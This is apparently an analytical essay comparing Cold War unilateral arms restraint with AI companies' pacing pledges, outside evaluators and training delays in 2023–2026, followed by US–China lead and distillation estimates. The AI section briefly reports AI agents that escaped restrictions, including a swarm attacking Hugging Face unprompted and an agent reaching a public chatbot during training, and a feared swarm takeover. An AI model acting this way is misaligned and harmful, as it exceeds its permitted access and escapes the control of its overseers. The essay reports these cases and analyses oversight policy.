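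A rival may also have nothing equivalent to give up. The Carter administration wanted to cancel the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. The Soviet Union had no such bomb, so the United States asked it for restraint in some other field. The Soviets proposed that both sides renounce neutron bombs, and the Americans rejected this as inadequate. Osgood's rule of letting the rival choose its own response would have avoided the quarrel, though it would not have produced a Soviet concession.

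A state may not reciprocate even when its capabilities match the initiator's. Russia and China had both tested anti-satellite weapons by 2022, but still declined to join the American pledge. Bidgood and Revill think nuclear initiatives have poor prospects now because the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals. They expect prospects to improve when funding and political support for those programmes level off. They suggest that the opportunity may already exist for space and biological weapons, but the Russian and Chinese response to the 2022 pledge is evidence against this for space.

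### Cost, belief and the risk of going first

The two Soviet troop cuts were the largest sacrifices in the table, but they did not bring the best responses. This counts against the idea that larger sacrifices do more to convince rivals. Eisenhower dismissed Khrushchev's cuts. NATO took months to respond to Gorbachev's, although his withdrawals from Eastern Europe went further than anything NATO had proposed in 14 years of talks. NATO later made some concessions of its own, such as giving up plans for a new short-range missile in Germany.

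The fastest responses, in 1963 and September 1991, followed steps that required little sacrifice. If one side can spare a weapon, a rival at the same stage often can too, so such steps tend to be easy to match. Quick reciprocation may show only that both sides had a surplus.

*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) gives a different account of which sacrifices convince an adversary. Bowen judges that American officials correctly assessed five of nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States. He argues that officials believed a signal when Soviet leaders had risked their own political positions by acting against a powerful group such as the military, and that how much the Soviet state gave up does not explain why some assessments were right and others wrong. In his view, the Americans misjudged the 1956 troop cut but correctly assessed the cuts announced in 1960 and 1988.

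This helps explain why a government believes a signal, but it can believe the signal and still not answer it. The United States did not match the 1960 cut, and Kennedy asked for more missiles the following year. A quick answer also does not require political courage from the initiator. Bush's armed services largely agreed with his cuts in 1991, and Gorbachev still replied in eight days.

A leader who takes Bowen's kind of risk may lose. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, Gorbachev's military adviser, and other senior officers were disappointed that the West would not consider cutting its navies, where it was furthest ahead. Conservatives thought Gorbachev had mismanaged both the troop cuts and events in Eastern Europe, and Bunn and Holloway write that many of them supported the coup against him in August 1991.

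Each failed attempt at unilateral restraint gave sceptics on one side an argument against the next. Soviet officers distrusted unilateral cuts partly because Khrushchev's reductions had hurt the armed forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Offense, Defense, and Unilateralism in Strategic Arms Control*. In 1987 General Dmitry Volkogonov compared unilateral disarmament to trying to applaud with one hand. American officials became similarly wary of unilateral restraint after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

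A sacrifice large enough to persuade a suspicious rival does the most damage if the rival ignores it, so the advice to make a real sacrifice conflicts with the need for a first step that a government can risk. The laboratory results point to the same problem, since subjects seldom risked cooperating when the first step was large.

Leaders have often made the step conditional, which limits the loss if the rival doesn't respond and protects them from critics at home. Bunn and Holloway think a conditional step may do less to change the rival's image of the initiator, though. In 1991 Bush instead chose cuts that he was ready to make even if the Soviet Union didn't respond. Such a step is safe to take first, but the rival learns little from it about what the initiator would sacrifice for better relations.

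Bunn and Holloway concluded in 1998 that conditional offers had worked most often, but the table shows no clear advantage for such offers. Rivals answered four of the seven conditional steps and four of the six unconditional ones. The conditional steps include Gorbachev's 1985 test halt, because he tied its length to American testing. Most of Bunn and Holloway's successes come from the 1960s, when leaders used conditions very often, so counting only successes makes conditions look more effective than they were.

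### Private talks, publicity and trust

Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks between Moscow and Washington came before every successful conditional measure after the Cuban missile crisis. To settle the crisis itself, the United States agreed to withdraw its missiles from Turkey after the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba, but only if the Soviets kept the bargain secret.

This supports Bidgood and Revill's advice to approach the rival privately first. But private approaches can also raise the success rate of announced steps without changing any rival's mind. A government that learns its rival will refuse may never announce the step, so historians don't count it as a failure.

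Secrecy also works against the public pressure Osgood relied on. Congress answered the Soviet test halts of 1983 and 1991 because members knew about them and could cite them in debate. Congressional restraint on anti-satellite tests lasted in one form or another until 1995, well after the original Soviet promise. A private offer to Reagan would not have produced these results. Private notice suits a step that only the rival's leaders can answer, but publicity is more useful when a legislature can act without them.

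Prior trust is harder to assess. Bidgood and Revill conclude that a fair amount of it must already exist for the rival to interpret a signal correctly. The dates partly fit this conclusion. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, notes that many arms controllers look back on 1988 to 1998 as a golden era, when the two sides concluded several treaties and also took unilateral steps in parallel.

Shared fear or convenience can evidently make up for some lack of trust. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958, when they trusted each other very little, and Khrushchev answered Kennedy only eight months after the missile crisis. Neither country attacked the other's reconnaissance satellites in the 1960s, although the Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane in 1960. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite into orbit over other countries' territory, so it could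 hardly object when the Americans did the same.

Osgood designed GRIT for rivals who distrust each other, so it could not work as intended if trust were strictly necessary. Bidgood and Revill also recommend unilateral steps when distrust rules out joint action. That recommendation is compatible with their conclusion about trust only if a rival can misread a step at first and still answer it later, as they think happened with nuclear testing after 1985.

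### The rival's own reasons, and the value of waiting

In most of the answered cases, the government that responded had something to gain at home or in its relations with other countries. The Soviet government needed to save money in 1991, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China in 1963. Reagan saw no such benefit in stopping nuclear tests in 1985, and a halt would have hindered his missile defence plan.

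This is probably the best single guide to whether a rival will reciprocate, but it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. A government that matched a step must have had some reason to, and a historian who looks for one will usually find it. In 1963, for example, American officials disagreed about whether the Soviet Union's quarrel with China would make Khrushchev more willing to negotiate or less.

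Persistence has a weaker record than Goldstein and Freeman's results suggest. Khrushchev cut his forces repeatedly over eight years without an American response. Gorbachev's first test halt lasted 19 months and the Russian missile moratorium lasted six and a half years, but neither brought a matching halt. The Soviet anti-satellite halt is the best example of persistence working, though Reagan never agreed to match it.

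The statistics and the case studies may measure different things. Goldstein and Freeman measured relations as a whole, which can improve while a particular dispute continues. Gorbachev failed to stop American tests in 1986, but over six years he also accepted inspections, withdrew troops and let Eastern Europe leave Soviet control. Bunn and Holloway judge that his troop cuts had more important long-term results than any other unilateral measure they studied. This evidence suggests that persistence gradually improves relations as a whole, so an initiator cannot expect it to secure a particular concession by a particular date.

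### What thirteen cases cannot settle

Six conditions that may each be present or absent can combine in 64 ways. Thirteen cases are too few to show which combinations matter, and many of the conditions occurred together. In 1991 the rivals had finished modernising, trusted each other more than before, needed to save money and had just signed a treaty. Any one of these might explain the quick reply, or all of them might have been necessary.

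Even the overall rate is uncertain. Eight of the thirteen steps were answered, which would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 35% to 82% if the thirteen were a random sample. But historians write about famous steps, and a step is more likely to become famous if something followed it, so the sample is not random.

The rate also depends on what counts as an answer. The rival's leaders fully matched a step within a year only in 1958, 1963 and September 1991, so counting only full matches reduces eight answers to three. The Biological Weapons Convention is a success if a Soviet signature is enough, but a disaster once Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons program that violated it, is included. The pause in Soviet testing after Kennedy's speech may have been a response or a coincidence.

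Researchers also disagree about what counts as an initiative. From 1966 to 1979 the United States did not increase its number of long-range missiles. In a 1987 book Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass treated this as restraint that sought reciprocation, and saw no reason to believe that the Soviets respond positively to restraint in offensive weapons. Bunn and Holloway do not count it as an initiative, because the United States was fitting its missiles with more warheads and, as far as they know, did not invite a Soviet response.

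A broader argument from the sceptics has the same problem. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) published the claim that American inaction has not led opponents to hold back, and has sometimes spurred them on. If so, a state gains nothing by quietly declining to build a weapon. But Osgood's plan required a state to announce its restraint and invite the other side to reciprocate, so the claim is stronger evidence against passive restraint than against GRIT.

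A step can also look more effective than it was if the same thing caused both the step and what followed it. Koch records that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest numerical reduction in so short a time. The end of the cold war would have produced some of that without Bush's speech. Baglione (1997), in *Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions*, argues that neither the collapse of Soviet power nor domestic politics alone explains the cuts of 1991. The leaders' choices may therefore have mattered, but this argument doesn't establish how much of the reduction they caused.

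The column on hidden cheating may be the least reliable. The full extent of the Soviet biological programme stayed hidden for about two decades. An entry of "None known" is good evidence that nobody cheated on atmospheric tests, which other countries can detect, but poor evidence that nobody cheated on warheads in storage. It is also too early to say much about the most recent cases.

Even honest conduct can be hard to recognise without agreed rules. After the 1991 cuts, the American navy removed almost everything connected with tactical nuclear weapons, while Russian captains kept training their crews to handle them. Russian officials told the Americans that naval regulations required the training until a binding treaty changed them. In January 2001 the American press reported that Russia was moving tactical weapons back into Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic. Poland asked for international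 inspections, but the State Department replied that it inspected nuclear storage sites only where an arms control agreement provided for it.

A Carnegie Endowment (2000) commentary cited the 1991 cuts and asked whether unilateral action on strategic weapons, which threaten the United States directly, would satisfy Americans. Governments have accepted unverified promises mainly when they could tolerate being wrong about the weapons involved. The successes in the table are therefore least informative about cases in which a rival's cheating would do the most harm.

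## Restraint among AI companies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have also tried restraint without an agreement. Companies that build the most capable models compete for customers and staff, so one that slows down to make its models safer may lose ground to its rivals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to one safety measure and asked rivals to follow. OpenAI, its main competitor, agreed within days. Two months later Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model, which was much harder for rivals to match.

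### The promise to pause

Anthropic says it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the policy worked. Anthropic defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. If it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, whatever its competitors did.

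OpenAI published a similar Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The two companies may have been following Anthropic or responding to the same public worries. A company also gives up little by adopting a framework until the framework stops it from doing something. Supporters also hoped that governments would find it easier to require a practice that most of the industry already followed.

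On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. GovAI reports that Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, in which the risk of catastrophe depends on every frontier developer and a company that slows down alone falls behind. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

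Critics replied that Anthropic was abandoning its experiment in binding itself, so outsiders would have to trust its judgement case by case. But even some people who wanted Anthropic to stop thought the old policy was a poor reason to do so. They thought that if it stopped for that reason, rivals would see a company that had promised too much and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

Anthropic's argument follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, and it is reasonable if rivals would never reciprocate. But withdrawing the promise made later promises less believable, much as the Soviet test series of 1961 made American officials wary of moratoriums. By June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported a pause only if several leading companies in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. Osgood had designed GRIT so that one side could act without waiting for such an agreement.

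### Amodei's plan and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) moved partway back towards acting alone. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer without being told to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

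His remedy was pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It did not mean halting training. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. They check whether it follows its own safety rules and report incidents, as supervisors do inside some banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
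3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei presented them as the way to verify any later promise to slow down.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but neither he nor Musk made a commitment in his reply.

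Musk's version would not slow recursive self-improvement, Amodei's first worry. Withholding a model from customers protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use it to build the next one.

In late September, executives from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord was voluntary, and President Trump proposed no regulation alongside it.

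Six companies had thus endorsed outside evaluation within three weeks of Amodei's essay. But an auditor who reviews safety practices may have far less access than an embedded evaluator. The signatories also had a self-interested reason to sign, since voluntary promises might help them avoid regulation.

### Letting the evaluators in

Anthropic's Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this account did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied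 seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Khrushchev had likewise feared what nuclear inspectors would discover. The problem may be worse in AI, because evaluators often need to see the methods that make a model capable in order to judge how dangerous it is.

Anthropic reached a compromise with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and takes no payment from AI companies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms, which were announced on 15 October. Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic could not veto their findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public. SecureBio, a newer partner, had less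 access and needed approval to publish.

Anthropic had carried out most of its promise about five weeks after making it. OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for its own evaluators in mid-October, according to *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* in Tom's Hardware. In December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised both companies' commitments in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but judged that neither was providing the full employee-like access it had promised.

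Even with complete access, evaluators could not prove a model safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that test results may reveal little about behaviour outside the test. But evaluators inside a company should find it easier to tell whether a large training run has started, which is also more useful for checking a promise to slow down.

### Two pauses with different purposes

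In September OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, and on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training and testing of its most capable models | Pretraining of the next model; smaller research projects continue |
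| Timing | September 2026 | Start moved from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks |
| Trigger | Security incidents, including an agent that reached a public chatbot during training | No incident, according to Amodei |
| Purpose | Safety and security work | Better protection against theft of the model, and better alignment with its intended behaviour |
| Message to rivals | OpenAI later cited the cost as a reason for common standards | Anthropic wants other companies to do the same |

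OpenAI was mainly repairing its own safeguards. A company whose agents escape their restrictions has reason to stop even if it has no competitors, so the pause is little evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down to reassure its competitors. Two months later, in a post on 30 November, OpenAI described the pause in broader terms, as a costly choice made without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

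Anthropic's decision to delay its next Claude model by at least six weeks is closer to a unilateral initiative. The company hopes that others will follow, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

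Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes smaller steps that Anthropic also took. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to make later ones more capable. Amodei wants the law to require all companies to wait about 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as the wait in Anthropic's trial.

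### Whether anyone slowed down

Anthropic was speeding up when Amodei called for a slower pace. On 5 November, METR published a study based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and on interviews with its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also warned that the gain might apply only to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

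If a company doubled its speed and then stopped all work for six weeks of the year, it would still make roughly 77% more progress than in the previous year, because 46 weeks at the new speed equal 92 at the old one. Anthropic has delayed only one stage of one model, so its delay probably slows it less than a complete stop would. METR's data end in late October, before the delay was public, and cannot show what difference it made.

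Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept launching frontier models, on the grounds that they meant to slow the pace, not stop. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it had planned to start pretraining the next model.

OpenAI published its November post a few hours after Amodei's essay. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. But the two men also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

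The post proposed a common rule rather than a matching delay. It also built on an essay OpenAI's chief scientist had published on 22 November, so it was probably not just a reply to Amodei. By early December, no rival had announced a delay to match Anthropic's, but they had only had a few days to do so.

### The episode by Osgood's rules

Anthropic followed several of Osgood's rules. It announced its first step, began it without waiting for OpenAI, and then took a larger one. It also kept a secure base by continuing to sell its existing models and do smaller research projects.

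It followed other rules less well. Osgood wanted the initiator to announce each step in advance, but Amodei revealed the delay on the last day of the month in which pretraining was due to begin. He also asked governments to require other companies to accept evaluators. Osgood would have objected to inviting companies to respond while asking governments to compel them, because he wanted the response to be voluntary.

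Some of these steps are easier to verify than others. METR's staff may be able to confirm the delay from inside Anthropic. OpenAI has proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and has published its own scores. InfoCom points out that these scores come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot check them.

### Early reciprocation or cheap talk

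Those who see early reciprocation can point to how quickly companies replied. OpenAI matched the evaluator pledge within days, four more companies then signed a weaker version, and Anthropic went further. In November, OpenAI also made an offer of its own, asking rivals to join it in promising never to build superintelligence if doing so meant giving up human control. The Kennedy administration likewise found in 1963 that the Soviets were answering its initiatives with new ones.

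*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a mechanism that could keep this going. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices attracted them to Anthropic. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practices once a few candidates have done so. Competition for staff would then create some of the pressure that Osgood expected from public opinion. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some applicants name a practice to fit in.

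Sceptics suspect that Anthropic's restraint serves its own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. To Vima reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump informally, has accused the company's leaders of a "regulatory capture agenda". Others regard its warnings about its own models as marketing. On this view, Anthropic gave up little by letting evaluators in, and a general slowdown would preserve its lead.

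Anthropic's shares rose by 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which suggests that investors did not expect it to cost much. But they may have been reacting to another part of the same essay, where he described how Claude was helping Anthropic to replace software it used to buy. Shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell that day.

An offer can be sincere even if the party making it stands to gain. Eisenhower's advisers expected the 1958 test halt to preserve an American lead, but it still stopped the tests for nearly three years. A leader gains from a slowdown that everyone matches, whether its motive is fear or greed, but loses ground if it slows down alone. The six-week wait is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the evaluators are. The next evidence will come in January, and Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready. If it does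 so while OpenAI and Google go ahead, the charge that its offer is only talk will be much harder to sustain.

So far, the companies have matched each other's steps to allow more scrutiny, but hardly any steps to slow development. This fits the earlier cases, in which rivals responded fastest to steps that were easy to match.

### Customers, shareholders and the law

A company is less free than a state to continue restraint that its rivals don't reciprocate. Its customers can move to a competitor, and its investors can sell their shares. Before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the company repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for the new DNA technologies, with Boeing's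 handling of the 737 Max. Boeing was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the plane's limitations, and people died.

Competition law creates another difficulty, because it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Unilateral steps have an advantage that Osgood never had to consider, since a company that slows down on its own has made no agreement. But the advantage would shrink if the company first sounded out its rivals in private, as Bidgood and Revill advise states to do.

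Unlike states, companies are also subject to a government. Congress or a regulator could remove the security dilemma among American companies by making them all slow down together. Trump has refused to do this for fear of losing ground to China. Amodei wants a law that would let officials block the training or use of models that fail to meet safety standards. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027.

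Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Under either law, American companies would no longer need to trust one another to slow down, but neither would bind a laboratory in China.

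## What the United States would lose by slowing AI alone

American officials who oppose a slowdown usually argue that China would not join it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Even if he is right about China, how much the United States would lose by slowing down alone depends on how far ahead it is and how much Chinese progress comes from following American companies.

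### The case for keeping the lead

In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" and suggested that the large American defence budget would then fail to protect the country (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Five days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium because "China will overlap us", though he accepted that companies might slow themselves down. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) also reports President Trump's view that "who wins AI wins".

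Nuclear powers deter each other because each can retaliate. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that this may not hold for hacking by AI. If the country with the better model can break into its rival's banks and keep its rival's hackers out, the rival cannot retaliate in kind. The problem shrinks if AI helps defenders more than attackers. Civilian progress may also reach the military quickly. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, describes Chinese papers on copying the reasoning of leading models, some of it for military purposes.

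AI also has civilian value, unlike nuclear artillery shells. Bush and Gorbachev could scrap the shells without making anyone poorer, but a country that slows AI delays products, profits and research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, supports preparing the option to slow down but warns governments not to take that decision lightly, because it would delay real benefits.

The most serious argument against slowing alone is that a lead in AI may compound. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, warns that AI may soon speed up AI research, just as Chinese developers lock in what they have copied from American models. MiniMax, a Chinese company, already claims that one of its models helped with its own training. If better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, a small lead grows by itself. The United States recovered from the Soviet testing lead of 1961, but it might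 never make up half a year lost in AI at the wrong moment.

Some people who make this argument have acted inconsistently with it. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month counted. But 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's chip sales abroad. His inconsistency suggests that Washington has ways to protect the lead besides building faster, such as restricting chip sales, but it doesn't refute the argument.

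### How large the lead is

In late 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published the most detailed case that the United States could slow down alone and stay ahead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, and Just Security gives the same figure as an average since 2023. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's estimate because Epoch dates models by public release, and Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

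Other estimates vary with what the researchers compare. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the gap closing for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also found a short gap, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found that Chinese models do worse on tests whose questions are secret. He told Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* that Chinese labs may be tailoring their models to public tests, possibly without meaning to. By November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes this partly to tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other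 Asian countries.

| Estimate by | Comparison | Chinese lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5, late 2026 | 6–7 |
| ChinaTalk | Epoch's average plus time held inside American companies | about 9 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight Chinese models against closed ones, 2026 | 4–7 (6–10 for most of 2025) |
| Mozilla | All open models against closed ones, September 2026 | 4.4 |
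| Tveit Ihle | Public tests, before June 2026 | 4–6 |
| Tveit Ihle | Private tests, before June 2026 | 8–10 |
| Tom's Hardware | Possible gap if controls on chips and copying hold | up to 9 |

Seven months is a reasonable middle figure for China's lag. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this means Chinese models now perform as American ones did seven months ago. China might need more or less time than that to reach today's frontier, depending on its chips and on how much help it gets.

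### Drafting

The United States' lead in AI is shorter than its advantage in computing power (compute) would suggest. According to ChinaTalk, IFP found that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

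In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting a model for outputs that can be used to train another. It costs little because the first developer has already paid for the trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. Chinese companies do the same with American models on a much larger scale. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

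ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, because a follower benefits in other ways too. A follower can buy last year's training data at a fraction of the price, and can read about methods that already work or steal them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, despite limited public information.

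IFP's ratio of 16 is four doublings of compute, so by its figures each doubling adds about 3¼ months to the lead. 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, and two doublings do come to 6.5 months. But the result depends heavily on the ratio of 16. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* used a ratio of five. At 3¼ months per doubling, these ratios would produce leads of only about 8.7 and 7.5 months, leaving little for distillation to explain. Both ratios compare whole countries, however, and comparing leading labs is probably a better guide to the frontier.

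Several specialists think distillation matters less than IFP thinks it does. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils. He thinks the copied data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, in which it practises on problems with checkable answers, and that the big gains come from that practice. Chinese labs could also hire experts at home to write the data, though this would be slower and more expensive. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the campaigns Anthropic first disclosed had a very mixed effect. Chan told a House committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress.

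On the other side, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's result. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has told his AI division not to distil other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thinks copying can close the gap but makes it hard to take the lead. He also had reason to avoid trouble with Washington, so his decision may not reflect only his view of distillation.

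Distillation may become harder. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its coding ability least, because customers can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. In the first campaigns, MiniMax concentrated on coding, which is also the skill most useful for automating AI research.

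### A year at half speed

Suppose the American lead is seven months and the United States develops AI at half its usual speed for a year. It makes six months of progress, measured at its old pace. If China keeps its full pace, it makes 12 months of progress, and the lead falls to 7 + 6 − 12 = 1 month.

If half of China's pace depends on drafting, that half slows with the United States, so China runs at 75% of its usual pace and makes nine months of progress. The lead falls to 7 + 6 − 9 = 4 months. In general, the loss is the length of the slowdown, times the share of speed the United States gives up, times the share of China's pace that does not depend on drafting, which here is 12 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3 months.

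| Assumption | Starting lead | American progress | Chinese progress | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China keeps its full pace | 7 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Half of China's pace depends on drafting | 7 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| The same, but American companies stop all drafting and China cannot replace it | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| China gets more chips and works a quarter faster | 7 | 6 | 15 | −2 |
| China automates its research after ten months; American companies may not | 7 | 6 | 14 | −1 |
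| Shorter lead, China at full pace | 4 | 6 | 12 | −2 |
| Shorter lead, half of China's pace depends on drafting | 4 | 6 | 9 | 1 |

The fifth row shows how compounding could reverse the result. The assumption is that an AI able to double the speed of research is three months of progress beyond today's American frontier. China starts seven months behind, so it reaches that point after ten months and makes four months of progress in the last two. It would then be one month ahead, and its lead would be growing. An American government would have to foresee this and end the slowdown before the tenth month.

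IFP's estimate that distillation recovers half the gap does not by itself show that half of China's pace depends on it. The two claims give the same result if distillation always recovers half of the gap that compute would create. In that case, the 13-month gap falls to 7 months after a year at half speed, distillation recovers half of that, and the United States ends 3.5 months ahead instead of 6.5. But if distillation always recovers 6.5 months, the lead falls to half a month. The first assumption is more plausible when the gap is small, because a lab has little to learn from a model hardly better than its own. mtslive's *America First* similarly argues that labs that depend on American models might not take the lead if those models stopped improving.

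### Limits on compute and automated research

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. That plan begins with an international agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead asks what the United States could do alone, and offers four options:

1. Order a temporary pause, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
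2. Make them use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the results of the safety work so that nobody gains by disguising other research as safety.
3. Let them use AI in their own research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. Set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors, with the same access as employees, decide whether each company stays below it.

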